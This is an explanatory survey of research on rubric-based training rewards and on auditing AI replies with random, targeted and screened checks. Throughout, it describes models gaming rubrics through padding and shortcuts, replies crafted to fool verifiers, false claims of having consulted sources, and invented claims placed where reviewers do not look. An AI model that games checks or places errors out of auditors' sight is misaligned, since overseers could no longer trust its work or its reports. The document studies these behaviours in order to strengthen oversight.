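The theory that effort moves to checked features predicts roughly this pattern, and the rubrics' content helps explain it. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of layout. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

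Longer replies can contain more errors even if each claim is as reliable as before. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed individual prompts through training, replies that met more presence criteria also made more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was no higher. If the painkiller reply grew by the same factor, its forty claims would become about 111, and at the same error rate its two false claims would become five or six. The four-criterion rubric would penalise the extra false claims only if they concerned the maximum dose or the other listed points.

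Using a stronger verifier more than halved the drop in overall rating but did not prevent it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the science run with the strong verifier, the trained model won only 37.6% of the overall comparisons.

This is the clearest experimental evidence that unlisted features can get worse, but the rubric partly covered some of these features. Criteria that required correct information had 3.6% of the weight, so part of the decline may come from giving correctness too little weight rather than none. Judges without a rubric also had criteria, because their instructions listed the features in the table, emphasised factual correctness and required them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate reply. That scoring rule is sensible for medical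 advice, but it favours the original model's shorter replies.

Mahmoud and colleagues used only AI models as judges, ran each training configuration once, and trained models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They also didn't test their explanation by changing the balance of the rubrics and training again. They link the milder effect on HealthBench to that benchmark's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. But the model never trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't explain why its overall rating fell less there. Length is a more likely reason, since replies to HealthBench prompts grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

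HealthBench also shows why a second rubric is a poor test for missing features. The same model's score on the benchmark's physician-written criteria rose from 21% to 31%, while its overall rating from judges without a rubric fell. The benchmark had revealed the weak verifier's errors, but it rewards many of the same additions as the training rubrics.

Rubrics could list more faults, but it's hard to know which ones. Gunjal and colleagues included "pitfall" criteria for common or serious errors, and removing them left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that a language model struggles to predict how another model will go wrong. In one of their examples, about treating a patient with bicarbonate, the only pitfall penalises a reply for not mentioning the risk of overcorrection, so it is in effect one more thing to include.

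### Scoring on a random subset of criteria

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. If "well organised" appears in thousands of rubrics, a model that opens every answer with a tidy summary earns credit each time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step but keeps at least three. It scores all replies in a group on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

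Randomly leaving out criteria scales the average training update by a constant factor but doesn't change its direction, if the advantage is measured before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It also adds noise, and adds more when a reply's advantage comes from a single criterion. Suppose one reply beats its group's average by 5 points on one criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of five. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both replies keep 2.5 points on average. But the standard deviation is 2.5 for the first reply, which keeps either 5 points or nothing, and 1.1 for the second, which usually keeps 2 or 3. The researchers expect this noise to slow the learning of shortcuts that exploit one criterion, though they present this as an intuition and not an established mechanism.

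They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, then tested them on two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the judge. The table shows each model's best score without dropout and its average score late in training, over steps 400 to 600.

| Model size and benchmark | Best score, no dropout | Late average, no dropout | Late average, 30% dropped | Late average, 50% dropped |
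|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the late decline in almost every case but barely changed the best score. In every row, a model without dropout that stopped at its peak would have beaten the late average with dropout. The method is therefore most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training. It adds almost no overhead because it requires no extra verifier calls.

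Dropping too many criteria can lower scores. On the medical prompts, leaving out 60% of them gave a late average half a point below no dropout, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what mattered. POW3R, a method that puts more weight on criteria whose verdicts vary most within a group, scored 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. It may have put more pressure on the criteria that the model was learning to exploit.

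Dropout works less well when some criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria all reward clear headings and each has a 50% chance of being left out, the reward for headings disappears only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which would remove that reward half the time. This further improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size.

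Dropout can't directly protect a feature that no criterion names. If the rubric has no criterion about relevance to the patient's case, no random part of it will have one either. Dropout may still protect such features indirectly by reducing the reward for a shortcut. Late in the science run without dropout, every reply reached the maximum length and many consisted of repeated headings and placeholder lists, while models trained with dropout kept more variety. But the stronger judge also used rubrics, and no judge without one assessed whether the replies were better overall. Each setting also had only one run.

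### Mechanical checks and restricted evidence

Some criteria don't need an AI model's opinion. If a rubric gives the maximum daily dose in milligrams, a language model can copy the number from the reply and a simple program can compare it with the correct one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method wherever possible and leaves the other criteria to an AI judge. Its tasks are questions about images, and about 61% of the criteria in its verifier's test set could be checked mechanically.

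They also limit what the AI model is given. The model that extracts a value from the reply isn't given the correct value, because it might report that instead of what the reply said. Neither it nor the judge is given the image, because a model that can work out the answer from the image may credit a reply that never stated it.

To test these precautions, Yu and colleagues wrote four kinds of faulty responses, 250 of each, and counted how often the verifier wrongly gave them credit.

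| Setting | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All precautions | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Correct values and other evidence visible | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No mechanical check | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% in every setting, so testing only those responses would not have shown the difference. The precautions helped modestly, but responses written to fool the verifier still succeeded 18% of the time. They succeeded 21.4% of the time on criteria with a mechanical check. The program compares values exactly, but it relies on an AI model to copy the right value from the response.

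The reward is zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. This prevents good performance on minor criteria from making up for serious failures, like the rule that rewards code for speed only when it is correct.

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter vision model on three collections of questions. Its average score on 15 benchmarks was 73.5 before training, 76.4 to 77.4 after training that rewarded only correct final answers, and 77.7 to 78.2 after training with their rubrics. Training without rubrics therefore produced most of the improvement. The two kinds of training also differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much hiding the evidence improved the trained model.

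These precautions make verdicts on the listed criteria more reliable but don't add any criteria, and the researchers acknowledge that their rubrics may leave out important steps. A strong preference for mechanical checks could even narrow the list, because a program can compare a dose with a number but can't easily tell whether advice suits an elderly patient with high blood pressure. Hiding evidence has a similar drawback. A judge who can't see the image is less likely to supply an answer that the response didn't give, but also can't notice a false statement about the image unless the text reveals it.

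### Revising criteria as the model changes

Fan and Yoon found that judges give credit for missing content, so their method, MetaRubric, has the judge give three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion. These rate whether the reply satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the relevant content, and whether it has evidence to support it. The criterion's credit is the lowest of the three scores. A vague remark about regional guidelines then earns full credit for "asks where the patient lives" only if the judge gets all three scores wrong.

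After each stage of training, the method adjusts the rubric. It gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model often fails, within limits that keep a minor criterion from outweighing a major one. A language model also proposes clearer wording for criteria that have proved ambiguous. The method accepts a revision only if it improves agreement with a panel of stronger judges and keeps the original requirement. By the end, it had revised 45% of the HealthBench criteria at least once, and the average criterion had grown from 41 words to 46.

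Because each criterion must keep its meaning, revisions can't make the rubric drift towards whatever the model already does. They also can't add a missing feature. If a rubric has no criterion for relevance to the patient's case, the revisions will clarify its wording and change its weights, but they won't add that criterion.

Another part of the reward does reach beyond the list. The judge gives the whole reply a score S for how well the evidence supports its claims, and a score Q that is the lowest of its marks for relevance, coherence and concision. The rubric reward is then

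min(criteria score, S) × (1 + Q)/2

Suppose the painkiller reply scores 0.9 on its criteria, but S is 0.4 because several other claims are doubtful and Q is 0.6 because it rambles. Its reward is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. Three of the features that fell in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues now affect every reply's score, even if its own rubric doesn't mention them. These general criteria help only with features that the developer thought to include, and only as far as the judge can assess them.

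Fan and Yoon didn't test the quality score Q separately, because every version they compared kept it. Removing the evidence checks, including S, lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the HealthBench-Hard accuracy measure by 1.2 points. Freezing both the wording and the weights lowered the score by 3.2 points, from 13.0.

The final rubric was less useful than the process that produced it. A new model trained on that rubric from the start scored 9.0 on the same measure, compared with 8.8 for an untrained model and 10.6 for a model trained in the ordinary way with a fixed rubric. Fan and Yoon suggest that the criteria most useful late in training may be the wrong ones to stress at the beginning. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may account for some of the difference.

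The clearest test is PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research with known answers. MetaRubric beat the standard GRPO learning algorithm with a fixed rubric by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points on three models. But Dr. GRPO, a modified version of that algorithm, came within two points of MetaRubric on all three. Much of the gain may therefore be possible without changing the rubric.

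### Searching for missing criteria before training

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the only remedy here designed to discover features that the developer left out. A language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion in a rubric, and a quality judge then checks whether the answer has a serious defect. If it does, a repair step adds or sharpens a criterion, and the new rubric must give the bad answer a lower score. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

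For example, a rubric for a question about France might check only that the answer names Paris as the capital. An answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks, so the repair adds a check on the city's location. For the painkiller question, the attacking model might write advice that is accurate on every point the rubric lists but suits a healthy thirty-year-old rather than the patient. If the quality judge recognises the problem, the repair adds a criterion for the patient's blood pressure and medicines.

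Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. On average, rubrics from a single prompt to a language model identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric without deliberately making them bad. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, averaging 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one group of tests, so the process mostly sharpened or replaced criteria.

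The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 everyday chatbot prompts and measured their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares whole answers. The smallest model's rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with the repaired rubrics, and to 22.8% with the best competing ones. For the other two models, the repaired rubrics' advantage over the best competitor was about 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points. Even the unrepaired rubrics raised the win rate for all three models, so training on a rubric doesn't always make answers worse in an overall comparison. Mahmoud and colleagues found the opposite with medical and science questions, longer training and judges told to look hard for factual errors. Without an experiment that changes these differences one at a time, it's unclear which matters most.

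The search can miss flaws in a rubric. In the main experiments, the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the bad answers, judged their quality and repaired the rubrics. If Gemini makes the same error about the maximum dose, it won't flag the false dose as a defect, and it could even add a criterion that rewards the error. The search also ends before training begins, so it won't fix flaws that the model being trained starts to exploit later, unless someone repeats the search with that model's replies.

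## How should a small number of checks be spent, and what does passing them prove?

Even with a complete rubric and an accurate verifier, a reviewer may have time to examine only part of a reply. The painkiller reply makes 40 claims, two of which are false, and its reviewer can look up five. If all five are true, the reviewer still has to decide how far to trust the other 35.

### What a pass is worth

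In the model that Bańka and Chudziak use, a reply with n claims is either reliable, with no false claims, or flawed, with f false ones. The reviewer picks b claims at random, checks them without error and passes the reply if all of them are true. A reliable reply always passes. A flawed one passes if the sample contains none of its false claims, which has probability

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. For the painkiller reply, q is 76%.

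Let p be the share of replies that are reliable. Reliable replies that pass make up p of the total, and flawed replies that pass make up (1 − p) × q. The predictive value of a pass is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

If half of all such replies are reliable and a flawed one has a 76% chance of passing, the probability that a reply that passes is reliable is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.76), or 57%. Fifteen minutes of checking, with no mistakes by the reviewer, has therefore raised the reviewer's confidence by seven percentage points. Finding a single false claim would have shown that the reply was flawed, since reliable replies contain none.

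A pass multiplies the odds that a reply is reliable by 1/q, here 1.31, whatever the odds were before. If 90% of the chatbot's replies are reliable, a reply that passes has a 92% chance of being reliable. Most of the reviewer's confidence in that reply comes from what they already knew about the chatbot.

The table shows the effect of adding true claims to a reply while the number of false claims stays at two, assuming that half of all replies are reliable.

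| Claims in the reply | Chance that a flawed reply passes five checks | Predictive value of a pass | Checks needed for 80% | Checks needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

Padding makes replies more likely to pass, but makes a pass less informative. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see it rise from 61% at 10 claims to 94% at 80, and might think quality had improved. To keep the predictive value of a pass constant, reviewers have to increase the number of checks roughly in proportion to the length of the reply.

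Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures in simulations, using replies they assembled from two datasets of labelled factual claims, FEVEROUS and FEVER. They sampled at random and used the labels as the reviewer's verdicts, so the simulations mostly check the arithmetic. They did not use replies written by a language model or checks by real reviewers.

When replies grew without becoming more accurate, with one claim in five false at every length, the predictive value fell only from 0.82 to 0.76. If the painkiller reply grew to 111 claims with five or six false ones, it would pass five checks 75–79% of the time, about as often as now, but it would contain more errors when it passed.

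Whether a predictive value of 57% is high enough depends on how much harm a flawed reply does compared with the good a reliable one does. If publishing a reliable reply does V units of good and publishing a flawed one does L units of harm, the clinic should publish only when the predictive value is at least L/(V + L). Five checks are therefore enough only if a flawed reply does at most 1.31 times as much harm as a reliable one does good. If it does nine times as much, the clinic needs a predictive value of 90%, which takes 27 checks, or 81 minutes at three minutes each.

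If the reviewer recognises a false claim only 70% of the time, a flawed reply passes five checks 83% of the time, and the predictive value drops to 55%. Even a reviewer who checks all forty claims has a 9% chance of missing both errors, so the predictive value can't exceed 92%.

The way the reviewer picks the claims matters too. Checking only one paragraph can miss errors that are clustered in another, although it is easier because neighbouring claims often come from the same source. If the reply has eight paragraphs of five claims each and both errors are in the same paragraph, a reviewer who checks one paragraph at random misses them 87.5% of the time.

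Random checks are much better for measuring a model's error rate than for certifying its individual replies, because five checks reveal little about one reply but can be combined across many. If reviewers check five random claims in each of 200 replies and find that 5% are false, the model's true error rate is probably within 1.4 percentage points of that.

### Random checks as a deterrent

Random checks can also change what a model writes, if a failed check lowers the reward in training. The idea comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that people commit offences when the gain exceeds the expected punishment. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. They say a model has an incentive to do something if training makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about punishment.

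Suppose the chatbot can state that it has consulted a drug database when it hasn't. The false statement raises its reward by Ω, because the reward model finds the reply more convincing. An honest reply earns r_A, and an audit that exposes the false statement replaces r_A with the lower reward r_M. If reviewers audit a share a of replies and always detect false statements, the average rewards are

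honest reply: r_A

false statement: (1 − a) × r_A + a × r_M + Ω

The honest reply earns more if

a × (r_A − r_M) > Ω

In other words, the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating.

This is why deterrence can work where detection is weak. Suppose the chatbot invents two of its forty claims to make the reply look more complete. Five random checks catch an invented claim only 24% of the time, so passing them is poor evidence that the reply is sound. But the chatbot still loses on average by inventing claims if the penalty for being caught is more than 4.2 times the gain. If training with such a penalty left invented claims in only 5% of replies, 95% would be reliable before any checks and 96% of those that passed would be, so nearly all of the confidence in a passing reply would come from the change in the model's behaviour.

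If a developer audits very few replies, such as one in a thousand, and sets an enormous penalty to compensate, the training signal becomes noisy. For example, cutting the audit rate from 10% to 1% and raising the penalty tenfold keeps the average penalty the same, but the model needs about 11 times as many replies to learn equally well.

Some training algorithms also limit the effect of a large penalty. GRPO, for example, divides each reply's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. Suppose seven honest replies in a group of eight earn the same reward. If the eighth earns more because of an undetected false statement, its advantage is +2.6, however small the gain. If reviewers detect the statement and penalize it, the advantage is −2.6, however large the penalty. Training then discourages false statements only if reviewers detect more than half of them. In practice, the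 honest replies' rewards vary, so a small gain produces a smaller advantage and a lower detection rate is enough. But above a certain size, a larger penalty has almost no further effect unless the developer leaves out the division.

Deterrence also requires the model to have some control over whether its reply is good. Agarwal and colleagues extend their model to cases where the reply comes out the opposite of what the model aimed for with probability ε, and where audits make mistakes. If an audit condemns a bad reply with probability T and a good one with probability F, the condition becomes

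a × (1 − 2ε) × (T − F) × (r_A − r_M) > Ω

With ε = 0.1, T = 0.7 and F = 0.1, the penalty must be about twice as large as with perfect audits. As ε approaches 0.5, no penalty is large enough, because aiming for a good reply hardly changes the result. The false maximum dose is such a case if nothing in the chatbot distinguishes it from a correct one. A penalty can still make that dose less likely, or teach the chatbot to decline such questions, but only after an audit has found the error.

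Predictable checks also fail because the condition for deterrence has to hold for every kind of reply that the model can tell apart, not just on average. If reviewers audit every reply about painkillers and none about antibiotics, the audit rate may average 50%, but the audits don't deter false statements about antibiotics. Randomly dropping criteria from a rubric makes scoring less predictable.

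### Training the auditor as well

Checking for false statements takes a lot of resources, so a developer may train a second model to select which replies to audit. In the system that Agarwal and colleagues propose, this model screens each reply and either accepts it or sends it to a procedure that is more thorough but takes more resources, such as a debate between AI models.

Training the auditor creates a new problem. Suppose it earns 10 points for exposing a bad reply, loses 2 for a false alarm and pays 1 for every audit. If a share h of replies are honest, an audit earns on average

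(1 − h) × 10 − h × 2 − 1

Auditing earns the auditor points on average only if fewer than 75% of replies are honest. Above that share, training teaches the auditor to stop auditing, and false statements start to gain points on average again. If a false statement gains 1 point and the penalty is 5, neither model has an incentive to change when 75% of replies are honest and the auditor checks 20% of them.

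Raising the penalty for false statements to 10 halves the audit rate in this balance to 10%, but honesty stays at 75%. To raise honesty, the developer has to reward the auditor more for each exposure. A reward of 40 points, for example, moves the balance to 93% honesty. Training may never settle at this point, because each model keeps adjusting to the other, so Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards as training proceeds.

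They tested this on programming problems, using 7-billion-parameter Qwen models as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined. The auditor read each program and either accepted it or wrote one test intended to make it fail. After each round of training, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had produced good results on separate problems.

With the changing rewards, the share of attempts that ended in a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%. It stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards and when the solver trained alone. On a different set of problems, the share was 57%, compared with 84% for a model trained with a simple fixed reward. But the solver also declined far more often there, and it solved fewer problems than the model with the fixed reward.

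Each method had only one training run. Most wrong programs are also honest failures, so the result is stronger evidence that penalties can teach a model when to decline than that penalties deter cheating. The auditor read every program, so the experiment doesn't test whether rare checks are enough.

A screen alone is a weak deterrent if the chatbot can learn what the screen misses. Suppose the screen flags 60% of false statements, and reviewers also examine a random 10% of the replies it accepts. Together they detect 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 64%. If the chatbot learns to write false statements that the screen never flags, only the random review can catch them, and detection falls to 10%. A penalty of twice the gain from a false statement would deter false statements at first but not later. A penalty of more than ten times the gain would deter them in both cases.

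### How many audits deterrence needs

A developer can avoid the auditor's incentive problem by fixing the audit rates in advance. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies this approach for fraud in welfare benefits and credit. In its model, applicants know the audit rates and report whatever benefits them most, and audits are always accurate. The paper looks for policies that work well even if applicants settle into the pattern of lying that is worst for the auditor.

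Their model also fits a chatbot that labels each reply as unchecked, partly checked or fully checked against a drug database. Suppose the labels earn 1, 2 and 4 points, and a false label loses 10 points if an audit exposes it. A chatbot that has checked nothing can earn 1 point honestly. To remove any gain from lying, reviewers must audit 10% of the "partly checked" replies and 30% of the "fully checked" ones, so that either false label also earns 1 point on average. If 1,000 honest replies are split equally among the three labels, this takes 133 audits.

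Now suppose the developer can afford 150 audits, but all 1,000 replies carry the label "fully checked". The audits reach only 15% of them, so a false label earns 4 − 0.15 × 10, or 2.5 points on average. That is more than an honest "partly checked" reply would earn, so the false labels continue. Das and colleagues prove that, whatever the policy, universal lying of this kind can sustain itself if the number of audits is no more than

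number of reports × (highest payment − second-highest payment) / penalty

In the example, the threshold is 1,000 × (4 − 2)/10, or 200 audits. The budget of 150 can preserve honesty where replies are already honest, but it can't reverse a habit that has already spread to every reply. This suggests developers should start auditing early in training, before such a habit forms.

Doubling the penalty halves the threshold. Das and colleagues also prove that a higher penalty never makes the auditor worse off, because the auditor can deter the same lies with fewer audits. Agarwal and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion because their auditor is free to stop checking.

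Das and colleagues find that adjusting the audit rates after seeing the labels gives no advantage when each audit has a cost but there is no fixed budget, provided that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments. Their results describe many independent applicants, whereas a single language model writes all the replies, so its habits may spread even faster.

Bańka and Chudziak's *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) found very little successful cheating in a simulation with language models, but the audits probably weren't the reason. GPT-4.1 played both a trader who proposed deals and a risk manager who approved or rejected them. The trader made four claims about each deal, for example that its risk was within the limit. Audits took place 30% of the time and checked one to four of the claims.

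When audits checked one random claim, 0.6% of approved deals broke the rules, compared with 1.0% when they checked all four. Bańka and Chudziak interpret this as a strong deterrent effect, but none of the single-claim audits failed, so the trader never received a penalty in that condition. The rate of rule-breaking approvals also stayed below 1% in a test with no audits.

The incentives in the simulation point the same way. In this model a trader who cheats gains V if the deal goes through and loses L if an audit exposes it. Ignoring small differences in the cost of writing the claims, cheating stops paying when

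chance of detection × (V + L) ≥ V

| Incentives | Detection needed to deter cheating | Share of approved deals that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| V = 1, L = 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| V = 2, L = 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| V = 1, L = 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

At an audit rate of 30%, the condition holds only in the last row, yet cheating was rare in all three rows. GPT-4.1 may have been disposed to report honestly, or the risk manager's rules may have blocked most bad deals. However, Bańka and Chudziak report more deceptive claims without audits when the temptation was high. A better test would train the trader on its profits and check whether it cheats when the audit rate falls below the threshold.

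### Choosing the most valuable check

Random checks treat all claims alike, but some errors matter far more than others. A check is valuable only if it can change what the reviewer does. For a claim that the reviewer would correct on finding it false, the value per minute is

chance that the claim is false × harm if it stays in / minutes needed to check it

The figures below are invented for the painkiller reply.

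| Claim | Chance it is false | Harm | Minutes | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum daily dose | 5% | 100 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Interaction with his blood-pressure drug | 10% | 100 | 10 | 1.0 |
| When to see a doctor | 5% | 20 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Year the painkiller was approved | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

A reviewer with fifteen minutes should check the top three claims. The claim most likely to be false is the least worth checking, because an error there would hurt nobody. The formula treats each claim separately, but if one serious error is enough to reject the whole reply, the reviewer can stop after finding one.

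Targeting the claims most likely to be wrong can make a pass much more informative. Suppose eight of the forty claims concern doses and interactions, and reviewers know from experience that both errors in a flawed reply are usually among them. Five random checks within that group miss both errors only 11% of the time. The predictive value of a pass is 90%, compared with 57% for five checks spread over the whole reply.

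### Screening many replies before checking a few

Targeting requires some cheap sign of where the errors are. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, examines how much such a sign can help when a reviewer screens K records cheaply and can fully check only B of them. A fraction p of the records are worth checking, and checking any of the others reveals nothing useful. You proves that, however the reviewer uses the screen, the average share of checks that land on worthwhile records is at most

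p + √(0.35 × J × K/B)

J is the information, in bits, that the screen gives about whether a record is worth checking. The number of extra useful checks can grow at most with √(J × K × B), so screening four times as many records can at most double that number.

Suppose 5% of 10,000 replies about painkillers give a dangerous dose, and pharmacists can fully check 100 replies. If they chose the 100 at random, they would find about five dangerous ones. A very weak screen might supply only 0.001 bits of information per reply about whether it is dangerous, compared with 0.29 bits for perfect knowledge. If the pharmacists used that screen to choose which replies to check, they could expect to find at most 24 dangerous ones.

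The usual policy is to check the B records with the highest screening scores. You shows that this policy achieves the same square-root growth when the screen is weak and K and B grow in proportion. If K grows while B stays fixed, and the scores follow a bell curve, the benefit grows only with the square root of the logarithm of K/B, because the highest scores in a very large sample are only slightly higher than those in a large one. Under these conditions, the pharmacists in the example would find only about seven dangerous replies, and screening 100,000 replies instead of 10,000 would raise this to about eight.

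More screening is worthwhile when the scores have a heavy tail, meaning that a few are extreme. The benefit then grows as a power of K/B. A program that looks for daily doses above the legal maximum might produce such scores, because it flags few replies and those flags are almost certainly right. Scores based on a general impression of carelessness are more likely to follow a bell curve.

The analysis assumes that the records are independent and that nobody writes them to get past the screen. An adversary could give false records the features that the screen associates with truth (You). A model can learn to do the same in training if replies that get past the screen receive more reward.

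### Where to inspect a long chain of steps

When an AI agent takes fifty steps to reach an answer, reviewers often check only the final result. A developer can try to learn from many such runs which steps tend to go wrong, but early mistakes are hard to trace. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) shows that a final result can carry almost no information about the early steps, and works out where to place inspections to recover that information.

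Let η be the largest share of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step that can survive one further step. Suppose that at each step a sound line of work has a 10% chance of going wrong, and one that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of recovering. Then η is (1 − 2 × 0.1)², or 0.64. To tell whether a particular step tends to go wrong, with a total error rate of ε, a developer needs at least

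(1 − ε)² / (η^d × Δ²)

runs, where d is the number of steps to the next inspection and Δ² measures how much the bad step changes the state of the work at first. With Δ² = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, this is about 350 runs if the next inspection is ten steps away, 280,000 if it is 25 steps away and 20 billion if it is 50 steps away.

Turned around, the formula gives the critical horizon, the furthest distance at which n runs can reveal a bad step:

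critical horizon = ln(n × Δ² / (1 − ε)²) / ln(1/η)

With 10,000 runs, the horizon in this example is about 17 steps. Two inspections that divide the fifty steps into nearly equal parts are just enough to bring every step within that horizon. Emadi proves that when η is the same for all steps, even spacing is the best policy for the hardest step because it minimizes the longest gap.

Inspections should be closer together where steps lose more information. Suppose an agent spends 30 steps on searches, with η = 0.95, and then 20 steps combining what it found, with η = 0.6. Each step uses up ln(1/η) of an allowance of 7.8, the numerator of the horizon formula. Emadi's method places each inspection as late as the allowance permits, which here means a single inspection after step 42. If the inspection were at the midpoint instead, the second half would exceed the allowance.

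Running the agent many times from the same starting point is a poor substitute for inspections, because the runs tend to make the same mistakes. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, even 500 runs are equivalent to about five independent ones. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 when a language model solved school mathematics problems. At that correlation, any number of runs is equivalent to at most about two independent ones.

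In simulated chains of 20 steps with three inspections, spacing the inspections evenly reduced the worst error by 40–47% compared with placing them early, late or at random. These chains had the same η at every step, so they satisfied the theory's assumptions. The theory also assumes that a short description of the work's current state is enough to predict what happens next. Measuring η for a real agent may be difficult.

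Fixed, evenly spaced inspections are also easy for a model to predict. If inspections always fall on steps 10, 20, 30 and so on, training may teach the model to take shortcuts on the other steps. A developer can instead pick a random starting point among the first ten steps and inspect every tenth step from there. Inspections are then never more than ten steps apart, and every step has a 10% chance of being inspected.

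### Choosing the next feature

Reviewers who rank several replies can also use what they have found so far to choose what to check next. If the clinic wants the best three of eight replies, it doesn't need to know the order within the top three or within the other five. The most useful check is one that could move a reply into or out of the top three.

Perets, Vainberg and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Active Feature Acquisition via LLM-Elicitation*, turn this idea into a rule. For each unread feature they calculate

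sum over undecided pairs of (expected separation × weight)

The expected separation is how much a feature would help to tell two options apart. The weight is highest for close pairs near the cut-off. Suppose a pair at the cut-off has a weight of 1 and a pair far from it has a weight of 0.2. Dose accuracy would separate the first pair by 2 points and the second by 1, for a weighted total of 2.2. Layout would separate them by 0.5 and 5 points, for a weighted total of 1.5. The reviewer should therefore check dose accuracy first, although layout would separate the pairs by more points before weighting.

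The researchers applied the rule to patients with inflammatory bowel disease, each with 216 measurements of gene activity. The task was to find which of 25 clinical traits had the strongest support. A language model described in advance how the measurements related to the traits, and an ordinary algorithm used that description to choose each measurement. After 150 measurements, the rule ordered 86.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 81.7% for a simpler rule that ignored the cut-off and 75.9% for taking measurements in random order.

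"Correctly" here means in agreement with what the same system would have concluded from all 216 measurements. Agreement with doctors' diagnoses improved much less. In a related test with one diagnosis at a time, the most accurate scoring method was right 73% of the time after 50 measurements in random order. Its accuracy fell by about seven percentage points when the algorithm chose the order. Two other methods improved by up to nine points but remained less accurate. A test of the full top-five ranking had only ten patients, too few to show a reliable difference.

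An algorithm that chooses checks using a mistaken model will reach that model's conclusion faster, whether or not the conclusion is right. If a reviewing system is built on the assumption that clarity predicts accuracy, it may decide between two closely matched answers by checking their clarity and never check the dose. Random checks of other features could reveal the mistake. The same risk exists when a second AI picks what the reviewer sees.

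### Targeted and random checks when the model adapts

Targeting helps only as long as errors stay where reviewers expect them. The table shows the chance that five checks find at least one of the two false claims if both are among the eight claims about doses and interactions, and if both are among the other 32.

| How the reviewer spends five checks | Both errors in doses and interactions | Both errors elsewhere |
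|---|---|---|
| At random over all forty claims | 24% | 24% |
| All five on doses and interactions | 89% | 0% |
| Three on doses and interactions, two elsewhere | 64% | 12% |

For replies written before anyone chose the targets, targeted checks (the middle row) are clearly best. But a model trained on the results may learn to invent claims only where nobody checks, and then purely targeted checks find nothing. Random checks can catch an invented claim anywhere, but they waste effort on harmless claims. The mixed policy keeps most of the benefit of targeting, and it still deters invention elsewhere if the penalty for a caught invention is more than about eight times the gain from an uncaught one.

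The model can't adapt in this way to errors it can't recognise. If it has learned a wrong dose from a faulty source, the error remains until training corrects it, and targeted checks are the quickest way to find it. Developers therefore have good reason to target checks for honest mistakes and randomise checks for invented claims. Das and colleagues' results suggest setting the audit rate for invented claims according to how much the model would gain from them, because it may still gain by inventing claims where reviewers have found few errors so far.

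Random checks also show when the targets are out of date. If reviewers find fewer errors in doses and interactions, the chatbot may have become more accurate, or it may be making its errors in other claims instead. If random checks of those other claims find more errors than before, the developer needs new targets.

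## Can AI assistance direct reviewers to the features that matter?

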